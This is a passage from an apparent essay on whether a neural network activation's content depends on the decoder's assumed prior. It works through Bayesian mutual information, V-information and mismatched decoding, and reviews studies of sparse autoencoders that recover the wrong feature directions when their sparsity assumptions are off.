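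Two companies could each train the earlier network, which stores two equal variables in one neuron, on different data. In one company's data, both variables are 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. In the other's, both are 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Perfect reconstruction requires the same weights in both cases, except that the sign of the whole code may be flipped. If the signs match, the two networks respond identically to every input, and no test of their weights, activations or outputs could distinguish them.

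But if training frequencies fix graded content, an activation of 1.41 conveys more bits about f₁ in the first network, where f₁ is rarer, than in the second. The learning histories could differ even more if the first company's variables were "wine" and "grapes" and the second's were "snow" and "ice". Someone who thinks history fixes content will say the two activations represent different things, while someone who looks only at how the network now responds will deny it. They can agree about every experiment on the networks, so their disagreement must be about what a theory of content should explain.

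## Whether a decoder with the wrong prior misreads the activation

No experiment on two identical networks can show whether their histories give their activations different contents. Experiments are more useful when two decoders disagree about a single network, because researchers can compare each decoder's conclusions with the inputs that occurred. If a decoder is wrong about which combinations of features occur, the objective view holds that it will misread some activations, while the decoder-relative view holds that it only reads them differently. Proponents of either view can still measure how well the decoder's probabilities fit the inputs.

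### Scoring a decoder's beliefs

Pimentel and Cotterell propose a measure for this, which they call Bayesian mutual information. Let P stand for the real probabilities and Q for the decoder's. If a variable turns out to have a value to which the decoder gave probability Q, the decoder's surprise is −log₂ Q bits, so an event it thought had a chance of one in eight gives a surprise of 3 bits. The measure averages this surprise over the values and activations that really occur, before and after the decoder sees the activation:

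H_PQ(fᵢ) = −Σ P(fᵢ) log₂ Q(fᵢ),

H_PQ(fᵢ | h) = −Σ P(fᵢ, h) log₂ Q(fᵢ | h).

Bayesian mutual information is the first quantity minus the second. It is ordinary mutual information when Q equals P, and it becomes the belief mutual information described earlier when Q replaces P everywhere.

Pimentel and Cotterell illustrate the difference with the agent mentioned earlier, which wrongly expects two independent variables to match. Each variable has c equally likely values. After seeing one variable, the agent assigns probability 2/(c + 1) to the matching value of the second and 1/(c + 1) to each remaining value. When c = 2, these probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

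- The true mutual information is 0, because the variables are independent.
- The belief mutual information is 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits, because the agent has become more certain.
- The Bayesian mutual information is 1 − 1.085 = −0.085 bits. The agent's average surprise has risen from 1 bit to ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 = 1.085 bits.

A negative value means that the agent would have done better to ignore what it saw.

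Pimentel and Cotterell also prove that Bayesian mutual information is never greater than true mutual information if the agent's initial probabilities are at least as close to the truth as the average of its probabilities after each observation. The average weights each observation by how often it really occurs, and closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the extra surprise from using the wrong probabilities).

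Suppose a neuron stores one variable, h = f₁, which is active half the time, but a decoder assumes it is active 1% of the time. The decoder's average surprise is 3.33 bits before it sees h and 0 afterwards, so its Bayesian mutual information is 3.33 bits, although there was only 1 bit to learn. The other 2.33 bits come from correcting the decoder's bad prior.

### The one-neuron code with the wrong prior

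In the code h = f₁ − f₂, suppose each variable is active with probability 0.5 but the decoder assumes 0.01. The four combinations of values then occur equally often. When h is 0, the decoder assigns a probability of 0.0001/0.9802, or about 0.0001, to both variables being active.

| Active variables | h | Surprise about f₁ before h (bits) | Surprise after h (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
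| f₁ only | 1 | 6.644 | 0 | 6.644 |
| f₂ only | −1 | 0.0145 | 0 | 0.0145 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.0145 | 0.0001 | 0.0144 |
| Both | 0 | 6.644 | 13.259 | −6.615 |

The four gains average 0.014 bits. The activation carries 0.5 bits about f₁, but the decoder computes 0.079 bits, which would be the average gain if its assumed prior were correct.

The figure of 0.014 bits is the net result of a large gain and a large loss that almost cancel. When only f₁ is active, the decoder assigns that state a probability of 1. When both variables are active, it assigns a probability close to 1 to f₁ being inactive. Its average surprise after seeing the activation is 3.31 bits, far more than the 1 bit for a prediction that uses the correct p of 0.5 without the activation.

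The condition for the upper bound fails here because the two divergences are 2.33 and 0.21 bits. The value of 0.014 is below 0.5, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Other mismatches have different effects:

| True p | Assumed p | Information in h about f₁ (bits) | Decoder credits itself with (bits) | Decoder obtains (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
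| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.079 | 0.079 | −6.42 |

In the second row, the decoder is underconfident. It treats h = 0 as uninformative, so it misses most of the available information, but it is rarely confident in a wrong answer.

In the last row, the decoder's estimate of how much it has learned equals the true amount of information, yet the activations make its beliefs about f₁ much less accurate. Erasing every activation would raise its score from −6.42 to 0. Pimentel and Cotterell show that processing can increase Bayesian mutual information, although it can never increase ordinary mutual information.

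These cases also differ in whether the error can be detected from the activations. If p is really 0.5, a decoder that assumes 0.01 predicts that h will be 0 on 98% of inputs, but h is 0 on only 50%. A defender of the decoder-relative view can call this an error without mentioning the real variables, because the prior gives false predictions about the activations themselves. If p is really 0.99, the error can't be detected this way, because each value of h occurs exactly as often as it would if p were 0.01.

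### Usable information and mismatched decoding

Bayesian mutual information is computed for one particular decoder. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduces V-information, which is computed for a family V of decoders. Like Bayesian mutual information, it is a difference between two average surprises, but each average is the lowest that any decoder in V can achieve. If V contains every possible decoder, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

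*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". For example, encrypting a text can make its information unusable for a family of simple decoders, and decrypting the text makes the information usable again.

In the one-neuron code, if the true value of p is 0.5, any family that includes the decoder with p = 0.5 can use the full 0.5 bits, even if most of its members assume another value. V-information therefore depends on what the decoders in a family can do with the activation under the real distribution, and an individual decoder's mistakes don't change it. In this respect it resembles Rathkopf's bits that a receiver can use.

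Pimentel and Cotterell connect the two measures. Under suitable conditions, an agent's Bayesian mutual information approaches the true mutual information as the agent learns from more examples, if the real distribution is among the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, it approaches the V-information of the agent's family of hypotheses. Each example must include the variable's real value along with the activation. A decoder that learns from activations alone has no such guarantee, as the last row of the table illustrates.

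Neuroscientists study a similar problem called mismatched decoding, which *Information loss associated with imperfect observation and mismatched decoding* traces to work by Merhav and colleagues in 1994. Typically, the decoder treats several neurons as independent when their activity is correlated. In *Mismatched Decoding in the Brain*, Oizumi, Ishii and colleagues (2010) built a series of simplified models that leave out correlations above a chosen order, and calculated how much information a decoder would lose by using each model.

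How much information a decoder loses through a false assumption can depend on the conditions. In *A General Framework for Investigating How Far the Decoding Process…* (2008), Oizumi and colleagues analysed the activity of cells in a vertebrate retina during short films of natural scenes, and found that a decoder could ignore all the correlations and lose almost no information. But *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes* reports severe losses in dim light when a decoder ignored noise that the cells shared.

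These decoders use a wrong model of how a stimulus produces the neurons' responses. The decoder in the one-neuron code has an exact model of how the variables produce the activation, and its only error is in how often it assumes they are active. In both cases, the researcher knows the right answer.

### Assuming too few active variables

A sparse autoencoder can go wrong in another way, because it has to learn the directions as well as the variables' values. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests the effect of assuming the wrong sparsity by varying L0, the average number of latents active per input.

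An L0 that is too low can corrupt the directions an autoencoder learns. For example, suppose "tree" and "sidewalk" are yes-or-no variables with perpendicular directions of length 1. One input in ten has only a tree, one in ten only a sidewalk, one in ten both, and the rest neither. An autoencoder with two latents and no constant terms is limited to one latent per input.

If its latents follow the true directions, it reconstructs every input perfectly except those with both, where it leaves out one variable and makes a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.1. Now tilt the "tree" latent towards "sidewalk" by an angle θ. Inputs with only a tree now have an error of sin²θ, while the error on inputs with both falls to 1 − sin 2θ. The average is

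0.1 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ).

For small angles, the second term falls faster than the first grows, so even a slight tilt reduces the average error. The best angle is about 32 degrees, which brings the error down to 0.038. Training that rewards accurate reconstruction will therefore move the latent away from the true direction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in trained autoencoders. In their smallest test, five variables had perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each was active with probability 0.4, so two were active on average, and the first variable was correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned the true directions. Another autoencoder started at the correct solution but had its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four variables each gained a component of the first variable's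 direction. This component was negative when the correlations were negative.

They then used 50 variables in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder again learned the true directions. At 18, many latents were right and others were mixtures, and at 5, every latent was affected. With an L0 of 5, the incorrect autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the true directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct one.

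An autoencoder that started with too high an L0 still found the right directions when training lowered the L0 to 11, but one that started too low did not fully recover when training raised it. The right directions were all perpendicular, so the wrong assumption and the correlations caused the errors without any superposition.

Even a suitable autoencoder may fail when several variables are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified sparse autoencoder that uses the same weights to read and to reconstruct. It proves that the autoencoder's best solution fully recovers the true variables in the limit where the probability that a variable is zero approaches 1, provided that the autoencoder has enough latents and the directions don't interfere positively. In that limit, almost every input with any active variable has exactly one.

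In one of the paper's examples, two neurons store three variables with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first variable has its own neuron. The other two use the one-neuron code, sharing a neuron that stores their difference, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second variable, the largest of the three, comes out smaller than the first, and the third is lost.

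Yet these values reproduce the activation exactly, so no decoder could determine from the activation that the true values were 1.0 and 0.8 instead of 0.2 and 0. The error therefore reflects missing information as much as a faulty decoder. How much sparsity is enough in practice also depends on how the variables share neurons. If they share neurons only in such pairs and each is active independently with probability 0.005, both members of a given pair are active on only one input in 40,000, but this arrangement stores only two variables per neuron.

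*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), reports large effects from other wrong assumptions in tests by Chen and colleagues on artificial data with 128 variables. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the directions when it kept 20 latents active and 23.4% when it kept 50. Another method, which makes assumptions about how often variables are active, recovered all the directions when its assumptions covered the real frequencies and 3.9% when they did not.

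### Good reconstruction of the wrong variables

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found widespread failure even when autoencoders assumed the right sparsity, which is the remedy these results suggest. They generated activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 variables with random directions. Each variable was active with probability 0.00625, so an average of 20 were active per input. They gave every autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true number of variables and the average number active.

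Three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the variables. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the true direction for only 3 of the 3,200 variables. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

This is surprising, because TopK makes the less accurate assumption. It allows exactly 20 active latents on every input, although only about 9% of the inputs have exactly 20 active variables. BatchTopK failed even though it fixes only the average, which fits the data better. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. If so, a false assumption can help a decoder learn the right directions when a more accurate one does not.

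They also gave the variables very different frequencies, as in real data. The four designs then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the variables and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

The activations in the first test probably contain enough information to determine the variables, according to Wu and Verdú's result described earlier, because the proportion of active variables (0.00625) is well below the ratio of neurons to variables (0.031). That result concerns very large layers and an ideal decoder that knows the directions, so it is only a guide here. But it suggests that the three designs missed variables that their activations could determine, and TopK's success supports this.

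*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports another negative result for the basic sparse autoencoder, which uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty. The data had 256 variables in 64 dimensions, with at most eight active on average. Some variables could be active only when another was, as "dog" applies only when "animal" does. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the 200 autoencoders recovered all the directions, and no group of 20 trained with the same settings recovered more than 3.6% of them on average. The share of latents in use was 10 to 28 times the share of variables that were active.

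A stronger penalty did not solve this. When half the possible pairs were nested in this way, the share of active latents rose from 31% at the weakest penalty to 48% at the strongest, while the true share was 2.4%. Plascencia doubled the training time in only one group, and the directions there barely changed. So the prior that a penalty implies in theory may be a poor guide to what a trained autoencoder does.

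Most of these scores compare only directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can have a latent with the right direction that is hardly ever active, because the autoencoder keeps only a few latents for each input and usually selects others. A score of 99.9% for directions therefore does not show that the autoencoder reads 99.9% of the variables correctly on each input.

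### Language models, where the true variables are unknown

Researchers can't calculate such a score for a language model because they have no list of the variables it really stores, but they can still check whether an autoencoder's assumptions fit the activations.

Lubana and colleagues did this in two language models for the prior described earlier, which assumes that positions are independent and expected sparsity is constant. At each position in a text, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary across texts. It rose steadily through the text but stayed nearly constant in artificial data they had built to have unchanging statistics. They also found that the activations at the preceding 500 tokens (words or parts of words) could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

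In both results, the activations themselves contradict the implied prior, as they did when a decoder expected h to be 0 on 98% of inputs but found it to be 0 on only 50%. But intrinsic dimension only approximates the number of active variables, and knowing that a prior is false isn't enough to identify which readings are wrong.

Lubana and colleagues derived one likely consequence of using the wrong prior. If activations vary smoothly in at least as many ways as an autoencoder has active latents, and the autoencoder reconstructs them accurately, it must assign different sets of latents to some nearly identical activations. A researcher might then mistake a gradual change in the text for a switch from one variable to another. Oizumi and colleagues found a similar problem in the retina, where assuming constant statistics during a changing film could make spurious correlations seem to carry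 much of the information.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a way to identify the right L0 without knowing the variables. In their artificial data, the learned directions overlapped least when L0 was correct. In the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best near that value. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so they may well mix variables.

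This evidence is indirect. In one layer of Gemma, a wide range of L0 values gave almost equally low overlap, and in another, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values.

Common tests of autoencoders may not detect such errors. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models but fixed some of their components at random values, or kept them close to random starting values. These versions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily their latents could be interpreted, 0.69 against 0.72 when classifiers used a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers edited latents to change the model's behaviour. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the trained latents are right, though the results don't show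 that they are wrong.

Researchers sometimes know a few of the relevant variables from other work. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Makelov and colleagues in which the language model GPT-2 small had to choose which of two names completes a sentence. Earlier research had identified the properties that matter for this task, so Makelov and colleagues could build a reference set of directions from labelled examples. Autoencoders trained on sentences from the task came close to this reference in tests of how changes to the activations affected the output. Autoencoders trained on general text did worse in every test, though the researchers had also spent less effort tuning them. Such a reference covers only the properties that someone has listed in advance.

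Other evidence is more encouraging. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that if activations are sums of a few directions, autoencoders with a suitable sparsity should recover the most common variables first and add rarer ones as they get larger. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two text embedding models. About 70% of the variables found with roughly 4,000 latents had a match at every larger size. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their variables. With a standard method that doesn't assume sparsity, the collections usually had no variables in common, and never more than 15%.

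This makes it unlikely that the latents are accidents of one training run. But all the autoencoders were built on the assumption of sparsity, and this shared bias could also explain why they agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with something researchers can check without an autoencoder.

### Whether a stipulated truth begs the question

In the artificial tests, researchers choose the variables, their directions and their frequencies, then generate the activations from them. They therefore know P(f | h), or can calculate it in principle, and don't have to choose among several real distributions. They count a decoder's output as an error when it differs from what they put in.

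A defender of the decoder-relative view can object that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because the researchers decided in advance which variables the activations represent. In the example with trees and sidewalks, one could describe the same data with three variables, "tree only", "sidewalk only" and "both", at most one of which is ever active. If the original directions are w₁ and w₂, the "both" variable has the direction w₁ + w₂. The activations and their frequencies would be unchanged, but a latent in the direction w₁ + w₂, which is a mixture under the original description, would be correct under the new one.

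This objection is limited because the two descriptions agree about which inputs contain a tree and differ only in vocabulary. Sometimes the activations also give a reason to prefer one vocabulary. Peng and colleagues prove that if a suitable sparse description with at most K active variables exists, and the inputs include a sufficiently varied range of values for every set of K variables, then no other suitable description can use fewer than K. Any description with a smaller vocabulary must use at least 2K variables on some input.

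The three-variable description falls outside this theorem only because its original variables are yes-or-no. If the amounts of tree and sidewalk vary separately, the activations for inputs with both no longer lie along one direction, and a single "both" variable cannot reproduce them. The variables that researchers stipulate as the true ones then also give the sparsest exact description of the activations. But sparsity is still an assumed standard for a good description, and a decoder can use a different one.

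Even a decoder with the right prior is sometimes wrong, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that a decoder misreads the activation. If p is 0.01 in the one-neuron code, a decoder with the right prior will be almost certain, when h = 0, that neither variable is active. It will be wrong on the rare inputs where both are active, but its probabilities are still correct. If p is 0.5 and the decoder assumes 0.01, it will still be almost certain that neither is active whenever h = 0, and it will be wrong half of those times. It is then systematically wrong about the inputs, however we describe the activation's content.

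A defender of the decoder-relative view could accept this and say that the activation still means "neither" *to that decoder*, which is therefore wrong about the input, as Paul Revere would have been wrong about the British route if he had the lantern code backwards. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the view's most striking claim, that two decoders can interpret an activation differently without either being mistaken. They may assign it different contents, but if both contents describe the same inputs, one can be wrong.

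The artificial tests can therefore support the claim that a decoder with false assumptions can draw false conclusions about the inputs, but using them to prove that the real distribution determines an activation's content would be circular. Newer benchmarks use more realistic data but have the same limitation, because researchers still choose the variables. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses up to 12,288 variables that are all equally likely to be active, while *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses 16,384 with very unequal frequencies.

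For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to collect passages that people have labelled, say for whether they mention wine, and calculate a decoder's Bayesian mutual information with those labels. The result would show how well the decoder's assumptions work for wine in that collection. It could differ for a collection with more French recipes, even with the same decoder and network.
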